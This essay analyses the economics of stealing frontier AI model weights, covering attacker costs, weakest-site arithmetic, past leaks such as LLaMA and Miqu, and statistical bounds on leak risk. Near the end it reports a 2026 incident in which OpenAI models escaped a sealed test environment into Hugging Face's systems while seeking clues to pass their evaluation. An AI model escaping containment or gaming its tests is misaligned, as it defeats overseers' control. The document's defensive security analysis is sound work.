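Let V be the value of the weights to the thief, c the cost of an attempt and s the chance that the attempt succeeds. On average, the attempt makes a profit if

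sV > c

An attempt to steal a model's weights that costs $1 million and succeeds 1 per cent of the time pays if the weights are worth more than $100 million to the thief. In general, an attempt pays if sV > c, where s is the chance of success, V is the value of the weights to the thief, and c is the cost of the attempt. If the police have a chance q of catching him, and prison would be as bad for him as losing F dollars, the condition becomes sV > c + qF.

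Attackers differ in c and s, so more kinds of attacker find the theft worthwhile as V rises. Suppose each attacker below is considering the same site and makes one attempt a year if the theft is worthwhile. The costs are RAND's budget limits for OC3, OC4 and OC5, and the other numbers are invented.

| Attackers | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Pays if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 crime syndicates | $1 million | 0.2% | $500 million |
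| 5 state agencies | $10 million | 1% | $1 billion |
| 1 top-priority state operation | $1 billion | 20% | $5 billion |

The site's yearly risk then depends on what the model is worth:

V = $100 million: nobody tries, so p = 0

V = $600 million: p = 1 − 0.998^20 ≈ 4 per cent

V = $2 billion: p = 1 − 0.998^20 × 0.99^5 ≈ 9 per cent

V = $10 billion: p = 1 − 0.998^20 × 0.99^5 × 0.8 ≈ 27 per cent

The site has the same locks, software and staff in all four cases. A developer that measured its security with an unimportant model would learn little about the risk to its best one.

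Repeated attempts raise p further. The experts' feasibility scores apply to a single operation, and RAND notes that the combined chance of success is higher if many attempts are likely. Twelve independent attempts with a 1 per cent chance each have an 11 per cent chance of at least one success. A thief who keeps trying until he succeeds spends c ÷ s on average, so if the first attempt was worth making, another is worth making after a failure. He has a reason to stop only if the failure changed something, for instance if it alerted the developer or he now thinks s is lower. Developers therefore benefit from detecting failed attempts, because they can close the route before the next one.

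Kocher and colleagues expected any protection technology in a major standard to attract extremely determined attacks. Deploying a model's weights at more sites does not increase the model's value, V, because every site holds the same file. But an attack method is worth more if it works on more models. If five developers rely on the same confidential-computing chip, a thief who learns to defeat it may get five models, and can justify spending up to five times as much on the research.

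### Criminals and states

The profit condition describes a criminal group fairly well, because the group wants money and can compare stealing weights with other crimes, such as locking up a hospital's files for ransom. The value V it gets from the weights may be far below the developer's loss. Lawful companies will mostly refuse to buy a stolen model, and the first buyer can make copies and undercut the group. The group could demand a ransom from the developer, but the developer couldn't check that the group had deleted its copy. That leaves using the model for the group's own fraud or hacking, which may be worth much less than the developer's business.

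For a state, V comes mostly from uses that have no market price. The state might want the model for espionage or weapons research, or to avoid falling behind a rival. The cost is hard to define too, because the state already pays its hackers and maintains their tools. One more operation adds little to sums like those RAND cites: an alleged $400 million to $800 million, roughly, that North Korea spends on cyber operations, and at least $3.7 billion budgeted for them by US defence in 2020.

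States can also get software flaws without buying them. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 study, says that China requires researchers and companies with any presence there to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its offensive cyber units.

A state doesn't have enough teams to attack every target. RAND describes the leading cyber nations as able to carry out standard OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and US agencies reportedly carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A state with that capacity would rank its possible targets and attack the top hundred or so. A model ranked 300th might be safe even if it were worth far more than it cost to steal. If the next version ranked 50th, the risk could jump within months. This is a simplification, but it shows why a developer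 can't infer a state's interest from a profit calculation.

Punishment also works differently, because a government won't imprison its own agents for obeying orders. F has to come from other governments, through sanctions or retaliation. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations to rank possible measures. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important.

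### The cheapest site

A thief who can compare sites pays the price of the cheapest one, and this tends to fall as the developer adds sites. Suppose that the cost of breaking into each site is random, independent of the others, and equally likely to be anywhere between $1 million and $100 million. The costs of n sites divide that range into n + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average. The expected cost of the cheapest site, in millions of dollars, is therefore

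1 + 99 ÷ (n + 1)

| Sites | Expected cost of the cheapest | Chance that at least one costs under $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.5 million | 9% |
| 9 | $10.9 million | 58% |
| 99 | About $2 million | Over 99.9% |

If an attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the model has to be worth $505 million for the theft to pay with one site, $109 million with nine sites and $20 million with 99. The first few extra sites reduce the thief's cost most. With 99 sites, an attempt costs about $2 million, and adding more sites can't bring that below $1 million.

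The example also suggests spending security money on the weakest sites. If the developer improved the best of its 99 sites until attack costs ranged from $1 million to $200 million, the cheapest site to attack would cost about $3 million. If it instead imposed a minimum standard, so that costs ranged from $20 million to $100 million, the cheapest would cost $20.8 million.

Economists have studied the same structure in public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. They had usually assumed that the amount of such a good was the sum of what people put in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule the amount equals the smallest contribution,

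X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is the contribution of person i. Under the best-shot rule it equals the largest. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to the reliability of systems that many people maintain. Keeping identical weights secret at many sites follows the weakest-link rule if the thief can identify the weakest site. Finding a bug in the software that all the sites share is closer to best shot, because one skilled team can find it and warn the others.

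Which site is easiest to steal weights from depends on the attacker. RAND warns that companies find it significantly harder to protect weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power on its own soil. The government of that country may easily steal weights from a well-guarded site that any foreign agency would find hard to breach.

Often a thief can't tell which site is weakest, because he doesn't know which administrator would take a bribe or where somebody left an unencrypted backup. He may not even know where the sites are. If he picks a site at random, he pays $50.5 million on average, however many sites there are.

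Most thieves are probably in between, able to investigate sites at some cost. Suppose it takes $1 million to study one site and learn what breaking in would cost. With 99 sites, the thief's best plan is to study them one at a time and attack the first that would cost less than about $15 million to break into. On average he studies seven sites for $7 million and then pays $8 million for the break-in, so the theft costs $15 million instead of $2 million. Developers therefore gain some protection by keeping the locations and defences of their sites secret, as long as they don't use secrecy as an excuse for a weak site.

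An attack on a shared supplier can make this search very easy. Nevo describes how hackers, probably from a Russian espionage group, hid a backdoor in updates from the software company SolarWinds, starting in 2019. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers then picked more than 200 of them for closer attention and had access for an estimated 14 months. A thief who tampered with software that every site installs could compare the sites from the inside before choosing one.

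### What is known about V and c

One limit on V is the cost of getting an equivalent model legitimately. A thief who could train one for $200 million would not pay much more than that to steal it, unless he needed it sooner. RAND cites reported training costs of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra and $78 million for GPT-4. Nevo adds that these figures leave out staff and infrastructure, so a thief saves more than the training cost.

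Both models are old, and developers rarely publish what newer ones cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 24 times as much computing to train as GPT-4, but labels the estimate speculative. Computing has become cheaper, so the cost of training probably grew by less than that.

Revenue is another rough sign of value. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. That is about $178 million a day, close to the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. A thief could not collect this revenue, because it comes from several models and because customers also pay for servers, support and a company they can hold liable. But even a small share of it would be worth billions to a rival company with its own data centres and customers.

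The evidence on c is weaker. Some tools have known prices, such as $180 for a USB cable that hides a device for controlling a computer by radio. RAND's figure of $500,000 for an unknown browser flaw illustrates how people estimate attack costs, rather than reporting a price somebody paid. A thief would usually need several tools and people who know how to combine them.

RAND's budget limits for whole operations are more useful here. The table shows the chance of success at which an attempt breaks even.

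| Cost of the attempt | V = $100 million | V = $1 billion | V = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $10 million | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | Can't pay | 100% | 10% |

A buyer who values the model at $1 billion, less than a week of Anthropic's revenue, could reasonably pay for a $10 million attempt with a 2 per cent chance of success. The expense of an ordinary state operation is therefore unlikely to deter an attacker who can use a leading model's weights at scale. The skill required, the risk of punishment and the difficulty of profiting from a stolen model are probably greater obstacles.

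### How quickly the value falls

Nobody has to steal a model if an equally good one is free to download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. It measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at around three months.

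Individual cases differ from the average. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 in January 2026, and its successor scored 151.6 in April. The GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scores are within each other's margins of error, so open models took between five and a half and eight and a half months to match GPT-5, depending on whether Kimi K2.5 counts as a match. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that training Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of the computing used for GPT-5, so the cost of replacing GPT-5 had fallen a lot by the time an open substitute appeared.

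Tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that such indices use simple, standardised setups rather than the tools that developers train their models to work with. But Cloutier and colleagues judge that the latest open models can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. Four to eight months seems a fair range for the lag, though it could be longer for a particular skill.

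Stealing a model stops being profitable once its remaining lead over open models is too short. If each day of lead is worth $10 million to an attacker, and a $10 million attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the attempt is profitable on average only when the model's value, V, is above $500 million, or 50 days' lead. With open models four months (122 days) behind, that stops being true 72 days after the model's release. If they are actually eight months behind, theft stays profitable until day 194.

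The time an extraction takes shortens the same lead. If open models lag by four months, a thief who starts on the day of release and needs the 118 days that Brown and colleagues calculated for text and images gets his copy just as an open model of similar quality appears. With tenfold compression, he finishes in 12 days and keeps most of his lead. For a commercial thief, p should therefore be highest soon after release, or even before it, and fall as the model ages.

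The danger of misuse does not fall when a better model comes out. Nevo says he is most concerned about somebody using a model "to do something terrible", and if a model can help with that, it doesn't matter to him that its developer has a better one a few months later. A model that can explain how to make a weapon can still do so when it is two generations old, and a group that wants to hurt people may not care whether its model is the best.

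A stolen copy adds no danger once an open developer has published a model that can do the same things and people can remove its safeguards, but it can do harm before then. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before the same capabilities become available without safeguards. If an open model would arrive in month six and a thief publishes stolen weights in month one, defenders lose five months of preparation.

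In computer security, fixing flaws can make an old model less harmful because it leaves the model fewer easy targets, even though its abilities stay the same. Defences against some other dangers, such as new pathogens, take much longer to build.

### AI and the cost of an attack

AI models are also becoming better at hacking, which changes c for every target. AISI has tested this on separate hacking tasks and in attacks on simulated networks. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it reports that they showed some of the largest jumps in capability since its testing began. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes a later AISI comparison, in which open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten, and much cheaper to run.

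A simulated network is a better test of the ability to steal weights than a single puzzle, because a thief has to get from the first machine they break into to the one that holds the weights. But success in a simulation doesn't show that an attacker could go unnoticed in a guarded data centre or copy terabytes out of it. A model that is good at software attacks also can't remove a drive from a server cabinet or smuggle it out of the building.

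Other measurements support this. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that rated 291 tasks by how long they take a person. The length of task that leading models could manage grew from 30 seconds in 2019 to roughly three hours in early 2026, doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. One OpenAI model went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. An attacker can therefore get some of the persistence that used to require a team by paying for more computing.

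An attacker must find a flaw and then build an exploit, the program that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, so it helps that an outside organisation also found a large advance.

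Exploits for flaws that have already been fixed show the clearest fall in price. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed the update is still vulnerable. The hard part used to be turning the fix into an exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and it built working exploits for eight of them by itself. From 21 fixes for the core of Windows, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result from October 2026 for GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. It produced exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet shipped. For a short time, such an exploit works even on a fully updated browser, much like one for the unknown flaw in RAND's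 $500,000 example.

A developer with many sites can update its own data centre in hours, but a customer may wait for a maintenance window, and an air-gapped site may wait until someone brings the update on a drive. Until then, the slowest site is open to an attack that no longer works on the others. Before AI, a thief might not have had an engineer free to build the exploit before the last site was updated.

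How much AI lowers the total cost of a theft depends on how much of that cost is software work. Suppose an operation spends $6 million on finding and exploiting flaws and $4 million on bribes, travel and equipment. If AI makes the software work ten times cheaper, the total falls from $10 million to $4.6 million. Even if the software work were free, the total would still be $4 million. For an insider who copies the weights onto a drive, c barely changes because the theft takes little software work.

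Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla classed 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. It sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After Mozilla gained access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

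A leading developer is well placed to benefit because it has its newest model before anyone else and can use it to search its own serving software for flaws before the attackers' models catch up. One repair can protect every site that installs it. If defenders find most of the flaws that an AI model could find, the remaining ones will be rarer and more expensive to find, and c may eventually rise. For now it's hard to say which side gains more. Defenders' prospects are probably better at the developer's own data centres than at customer sites that are slow to install repairs.

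### Who pays for a site's security

The operator of a customer's site usually pays for the site's guards and staff, but the developer loses the most if the weights leak. *Economics*, a chapter in the same textbook as *Copyright and DRM*, says researchers realised around 2000 that many security failures came more from wrong incentives than from technical errors.

DVD players were an early example. Kocher and colleagues observed that manufacturers bore the cost of protecting films but didn't receive the benefit. Some seemed to weaken their products on purpose. Film studios used region codes to stop discs from one part of the world playing in another, but on many players a secret sequence of buttons turned the restriction off. The manufacturer gained sales to people who wanted this and lost nothing when the protection failed. Kocher's company eventually stopped auditing manufacturers' implementations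 of the DVD protection. The manufacturers had only wanted written proof that another company's player was worse, and showed no interest in fixing their own.

The operator of an AI site is less careless than that, one hopes, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose a measure would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent at one site. With invented losses, it is worth this much to each party:

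| Who bears the loss | Loss from a leak | Value of the measure per year |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| Developer | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Everyone else | $10 billion | $50 million |

If the measure costs $2 million a year, the operator won't buy it, although the developer would. If it costs $20 million, neither will, even though the public would gain more than twice that. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. Several of them work for a firm that sells security services to AI companies, and they disclose that the firm may benefit from the recommendations. Even so, the gap between commercial and public benefit exists whenever a leak would harm people outside the contract.

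Free riding makes the problem worse when there are many operators. Varian notes that people tend to contribute too little to a public good that depends on voluntary effort. In the weakest-link case, an operator gains little by improving his own site if he expects another to stay weak, because the thief will go to the weak one. The operator with the least to lose may then determine how secure the whole deployment is.

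A developer can narrow the first gap by paying for the measure or requiring it in the contract. A penalty for leaks would also help, but the developer can collect only if the operator has the money and the developer can prove where the weights came from. If the developer can't tell which of 100 sites leaked them, no operator has much reason to fear the penalty.

Kocher and colleagues suggested that studios allow only well-protected players to show their newest and best films, so that a manufacturer with poor security would have a worse product to sell. An AI developer could similarly offer its newest model first to sites that pass an inspection. An operator that wanted to keep its customers would then have a reason to improve security before anything went wrong.

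## What past leaks show about the odds

All these calculations depend on p, the yearly risk at a site, which nobody has measured for a leading AI model, so the obvious place to look is past leaks. At least three models with restricted weights have ended up on public websites: an image model from the subscription service NovelAI, Meta's LLaMA, and a language model from the French company Mistral that became known as Miqu.

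| | NovelAI's image model | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held copies | Its developer, Anlatan | Meta and the researchers, officials and civil society groups it approved | Mistral and its early-access customers |
| Number of outside holders | None known | Unknown | "A few" customers |
| Protection | A private code repository; the rest is unknown | An application process and personal download links | A watermark |
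| How it got out | Probably through a data breach | Apparently a recipient shared it | A customer's employee uploaded it |
| Time to public spread | Within eight weeks of the breach | One week after Meta first offered it | The day of the upload; time since delivery unknown |
| Developer's response | Takedown request | Takedown requests, same release policy | A request for credit |

### How the three models got out

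On 3 October 2022, NovelAI added an image generator, a customised version of the openly published model Stable Diffusion that subscribers could use only through the company's service. The company suffered a data breach three days later. At the end of November, the company, Anlatan (2022), asked GitHub to remove a repository and 23 copies derived from it because they linked to leaked software. It wrote that this was the second time it had caught this user distributing "our model and development code". Some of the code came from a private repository that the user had no permission to access. Anlatan didn't explain in the notice how the breach happened or where it had stored the model, so we can't tell from the notice which defence failed.

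LLaMA leaked differently, because Meta had deliberately given copies to outsiders, approving applicants case by case. The files began to spread on 3 March 2023, when somebody posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

The most detailed account of the next few hours comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who writes as shawwn. He started downloading LLaMA through BitTorrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived he found a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the person who leaked the model. Through this link the files came straight from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. The four versions of LLaMA have 118 billion parameters in total, so at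 two bytes each the whole family takes about 18 minutes at that speed:

236,000 megabytes ÷ 220 megabytes per second ≈ 1,070 seconds

Presser publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then copied the files to a storage service that charged nothing for outgoing data, and 90 minutes later anyone could download LLaMA from there. Sending such large files to thousands of people would normally have cost him thousands of dollars. Meta reacted quickly by most standards, but this delayed public access by only about an hour and a half.

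Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by comparing the link with its list of recipients. This was a plausible guess about how Meta kept its records. If Presser was right, the leaker was traceable from the start and leaked anyway, either by accident or without caring about being identified.

Many people who tried the leaked model at first thought it was poor. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which among other things did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. He changed a few of them, and the answers improved at once. A thief may need some skill to get good results from stolen weights, but in this case one enthusiast found settings that everyone could use within days of the leak.

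In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a Meta spokesperson said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not end its open research practices. In June, US senators Hawley (2023) and Blumenthal wrote to the company, calling the protections "seemingly minimal" and saying Meta should have known that the model would spread. They also asked how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. No public answer to the first question has turned up, and a leak rate can't be calculated without that number.

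An unknown user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face on about 28 January 2024, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. In early tests it scored close to GPT-4 on one benchmark, and people began to suspect that it came from Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days. VentureBeat quotes him blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The customer had received a copy that was quantised (compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits) and watermarked (secretly marked to show its origin). Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working with "a few selected customers".

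He left a comment under the files suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand that Hugging Face take them down. By then another user had converted the compressed file back to an ordinary format, which makes further training easier. The Decoder reported that in most early tests Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published openly, so even an old model was worth having.

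A possible fourth case is Stable Diffusion itself, which reportedly leaked on 4chan before its official release in August 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. Its developer, Stability AI, was about to release the weights for free anyway, so the leak only gave people earlier access.

### Holders with permission

Meta and Mistral had already provided the weights in plaintext on recipients' own machines, and the recipients were entitled to download them, so they had no need to hide the download. To leak the weights, they only had to upload them somewhere else, and no trusted execution environment or limit on outgoing data prevented this. These leaks therefore provide almost no evidence about how likely someone is to extract a model from sealed hardware.

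Past leaks are better evidence about the risk from people with access. The number of organisations that have a model is a poor guide to the number of people who can leak it. Mistral had shared the model with only a few customers, but an employee of one of them leaked it.

In April 2026, somebody reportedly gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of a software security company, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people across those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. He was talking about people who could use the model, not people who had its weights. A customer that keeps the weights on its own servers may be able to have far fewer administrators than users, and limiting the number of administrators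 is one of the main things a developer can ask of it.

Money doesn't seem to have been the motive in either case. Whoever shared LLaMA gave it away, Presser found it "very gratifying" that others could use his mirror, and Mensch attributed the Miqu leak to enthusiasm. The profit condition, sV > c, would not have predicted these leaks, though it may describe a crime syndicate. Leaking a file you already have takes very little effort or money, so even a weak motive is enough, and a developer can't assume that a model of little commercial value is safe with its recipients.

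It is tempting to calculate a rate from LLaMA. Suppose, since the real number is unknown, that 500 recipients had held the files for a week:

500 holders × 7 ÷ 365 ≈ 10 holder-years

One leak in 10 holder-years is a rate of 10 per cent per holder per year. With 5,000 recipients, the estimate would be 1 per cent. Because these estimates are based on a single leak, they are very uncertain. Even if the number of recipients were known exactly, a 95 per cent range would run from about a fortieth of the estimate to more than five times the estimate.

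Any such figure also overstates the leak rate. LLaMA is in the calculation because it leaked, while models that a few customers received and kept to themselves are left out because they make no news and nobody has a list of them. The invented figures of 1 to 10 per cent should not be applied to a national laboratory, where the administrators have security clearances and a great deal to lose.

### Models inside phones

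Phones are a closer match to weights on a customer's hardware, because the owner has the device for as long as he likes. But the models are small and mostly cheap, and developers have put little effort into protecting them. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *Amulet*, a proposal for hiding models on phones and laptops, that such devices often store models in plaintext. An owner who can get at the app's files can copy the model. Because this reflects neglect, it doesn't indicate how a serious defence would fare.

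Researchers have designed serious defences too, and the history of those is more instructive. Many phones have a trusted execution environment, but its memory is usually too small for the whole model. A developer can feed the model through it in slices, which is slow. The alternative is to keep part of the work outside:

- *DarkneTZ* put only some layers inside the protected area, so the owner could read all the others.
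- *ShadowNet* kept all the large layers outside but disguised their weights with a mathematical transformation, which the protected area reversed after each step. Later researchers found that patterns in the disguised weights still gave information away.
- *GroupCover* demonstrated a detailed attack of this kind, by searching for similarities among the disguised weights, and proposed a better disguise.
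- *ArrowCloak* then had to defend against attacks that compare the directions of weights.

A developer might disguise the weights 1, 2 and 3 by multiplying them by a secret factor of 5, so that the device's owner sees 5, 10 and 15. This hides the original values but keeps their proportions. If the developer started from a published model, as many do, the owner can look there for weights with the same proportions and work out the factor.

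Mao and colleagues use stronger random transformations and offer a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. The protected model takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to answer as an unprotected one. The proof assumes that nobody can see inside the trusted execution environment, but cheap interposers have already broken that assumption on server processors.

Academics carried out all these attacks and published them so that others could repair the flaws. The attacks don't provide a yearly rate of theft, but they show that several designs looked sound only until somebody studied them closely. A customer with a valuable model on their premises has every opportunity to study the design that protects it.

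### The search for a stolen frontier model

Nothing comparable is publicly known to have happened to the weights of a leading closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that there was no confirmed theft up to December 2025. That seems slightly too strong if the "model" in Anlatan's notice means the weight file, as it probably does. The conclusion appears to be right for the most capable closed models, and no confirmed case seems to have come to light between December 2025 and early October 2026.

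In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error. That code controls how the tool works with the model and cannot substitute for the weights. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) lists the leak together with Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies had used networks of accounts to copy Claude's capabilities.

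Copying through accounts is a more serious loss. The copier asks the model a huge number of questions and trains his own model on the answers. He ends up with a different model, which may be worse than the original, and he needs the developer's service for as long as he is copying. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026). This kind of copying doesn't require defeating the protection at any site, so it isn't evidence about p and shouldn't be counted as an extraction, even though headlines tend to call it "stealing".

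As far as anyone has reported, the people who got into Mythos Preview didn't have its weights either. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's environment. The group was reportedly still using the model when the story came out, at least two weeks after the model's release. Anthropic can revoke this kind of access by closing an account or disconnecting a supplier, which would leave the group with no way to run the model.

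In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported this under the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". "Escape" here means that the models got past the limits of a test. An AI agent can send commands to outside computers while its weights stay on the developer's servers. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026), the models were looking for clues about how to pass their evaluation. The incident bears on the odds in one respect, because OpenAI had designed the test environment to be sealed, and its models found a way out that its engineers had missed.

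### Three hundred clean site-years

A developer with no known leak would like to take this as evidence that its sites are secure. How much evidence it is depends on how many site-years it has. For independent sites, the chance of m site-years without a leak is again (1 − p)^m. Risks that would make such a record very unlikely, say less than 5 per cent, can be ruled out with reasonable confidence. The highest risk that survives this test solves

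(1 − p)^m = 0.05

which for large m gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ m

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Take a hypothetical developer with 100 sites and three years without a leak, or 300 site-years. The upper bound is 1 per cent a year. If that were the true value, another 300 site-years would bring at least one leak with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The developer can have a perfect record and still be almost certain to lose the weights within the next three years.

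The bound is the worst case that fits the record, and the true risk may be far lower. The trouble is that quite different risks would produce the same record:

| True yearly risk per site | Chance of 300 site-years without a leak |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.3% | 41% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 3% | 0.01% |

A clean record of this length makes a leak rate of 3 per cent very hard to believe, but it barely helps to distinguish 0.01 per cent from 0.1 per cent. That difference matters because a rate of 0.01 per cent means a 3 per cent chance of a leak over the next three years, while 0.1 per cent means a 26 per cent chance.

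To keep the total risk at 100 sites below 5 per cent over three years, p at each site must be no more than 0.017 per cent a year. Confirming this from a clean record alone would take about 17,500 site-years, or 175 years with 100 sites. The relevant record is much shorter than 300 site-years because closed models on customers' own premises are so new. If there were 50 such installations, each a year old, a clean record would put the upper bound on p at about 6 per cent a year.

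Pooling the records of different sites helps only if the sites are similar. Fifty site-years without a leak at a developer's own data centres are weak evidence about the security of a server in a customer's basement. A site-year in 2023 was also an easier test than one now, because the models were less valuable and attackers had weaker hacking tools.

For flaws that all the sites share, the record is shorter still. The 100 sites went through the same three years together, so a weakness in the key server had three years in which to cause a leak, not 300. If shared breaks arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the bound comes from

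exp(−3λ) = 0.05

and λ is about 1. Three clean years at 100 sites are compatible with a shared break once a year on average. Opening more sites would not improve this, because only time does. A developer that wants to know whether its key server is sound will learn far more by paying people to attack it than by waiting.

### Thefts that nobody reports

So far the calculation assumes that the developer would know about a leak. LLaMA and Miqu were public within hours of the first upload, but an intelligence service has no reason to upload anything. If only a share d of thefts ever becomes known, the bound rises to

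p ≈ 3 ÷ (d × m)

If d, the chance that a theft is detected, is 10 per cent, then 300 site-years with no known theft are consistent with a risk as high as 10 per cent a year. Delayed detection also raises the bound. If those site-years come from 100 sites over three years, and thefts typically take two years to come to light, only the first year has effectively been checked, and the bound rises from 1 per cent a year to 3 per cent.

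Grimes's range for conspiracies, 4 to 245 exposures per million members a year, gives a rough idea of d, because a secret theft is itself a secret that a group has to keep. Suppose that only the specialists in the operation know about the theft, 100 of them at OC4 or 1,000 at OC5:

| People who know | Exposed within three years, lowest value | Exposed within three years, highest value | Exposed within ten years, highest value |
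|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 7% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 52% | 91% |

On these figures, a standard state operation would very probably stay secret for longer than the model stays valuable. Even if d is 7 per cent, the top of Grimes's range for 100 people over three years, 300 clean site-years are compatible with a yearly risk of about 14 per cent at every site.

Grimes could only study scandals that had come out, so his sample leaves out groups that kept their secrets. His estimates of the chance of exposure are therefore probably too high, and real thefts may stay hidden for longer than the table suggests. But his model covers only leaks by the people involved. A developer may also find an intruder in its logs, or an allied intelligence service may warn it, and either would raise d. A developer that discovered a theft might still keep it secret, and the theft would then be missing from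 the public record.

The public record is much better evidence against open leaks. Thousands of people look for new models on Hugging Face and 4chan, and within days Miqu's users suspected where it came from. If someone had put the weights of a leading closed model online, the public would almost certainly have found out. For open leaks, d is therefore close to 1 and the simple bound of 3 ÷ m applies.

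## Designs that reduce what one break can yield

A developer that can't measure p can still choose designs that would help whatever its value. A design can reduce the number of sites, the share of the weights at each site, the exposure time, the chance of a break, or the value of what a thief gets. Most designs also make the model slower, more expensive or less convenient, so a lot depends on what customers will accept.

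### Fewer sites

Some copies of the weights serve no customers. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own computers and laptops, and expects developers to confine them to data centres. RAND's 2024 advice to centralise copies also applies to these, and developers lose very little by deleting them.

A further step is to serve the model from fewer buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping weights in the data centre where the model was trained and perhaps a few others. This is mainly to help verification, because inspectors enforcing an agreement on AI would have to monitor every place where the model runs. The paper also warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to build.

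In August 2026 RAND published a design for buildings of this kind, which it calls secure inference data centres. It combines three techniques:

- Partitioning divides the system into compartments, so that an intruder in one doesn't automatically reach the others.
- A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction, for example an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No software command can reverse it.
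- Formal verification means that engineers write down the rules for exchanges between compartments as mathematics and prove that the design can't break them.

A model's answers still have to leave the building, and an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic. If the traffic is only a few megabytes of text a day, the theft would take centuries, as in the earlier example of a site with 1,000 users. Proofs also hold only under their assumptions, so a proof about the protocol between two compartments doesn't cover a technician who takes a bribe.

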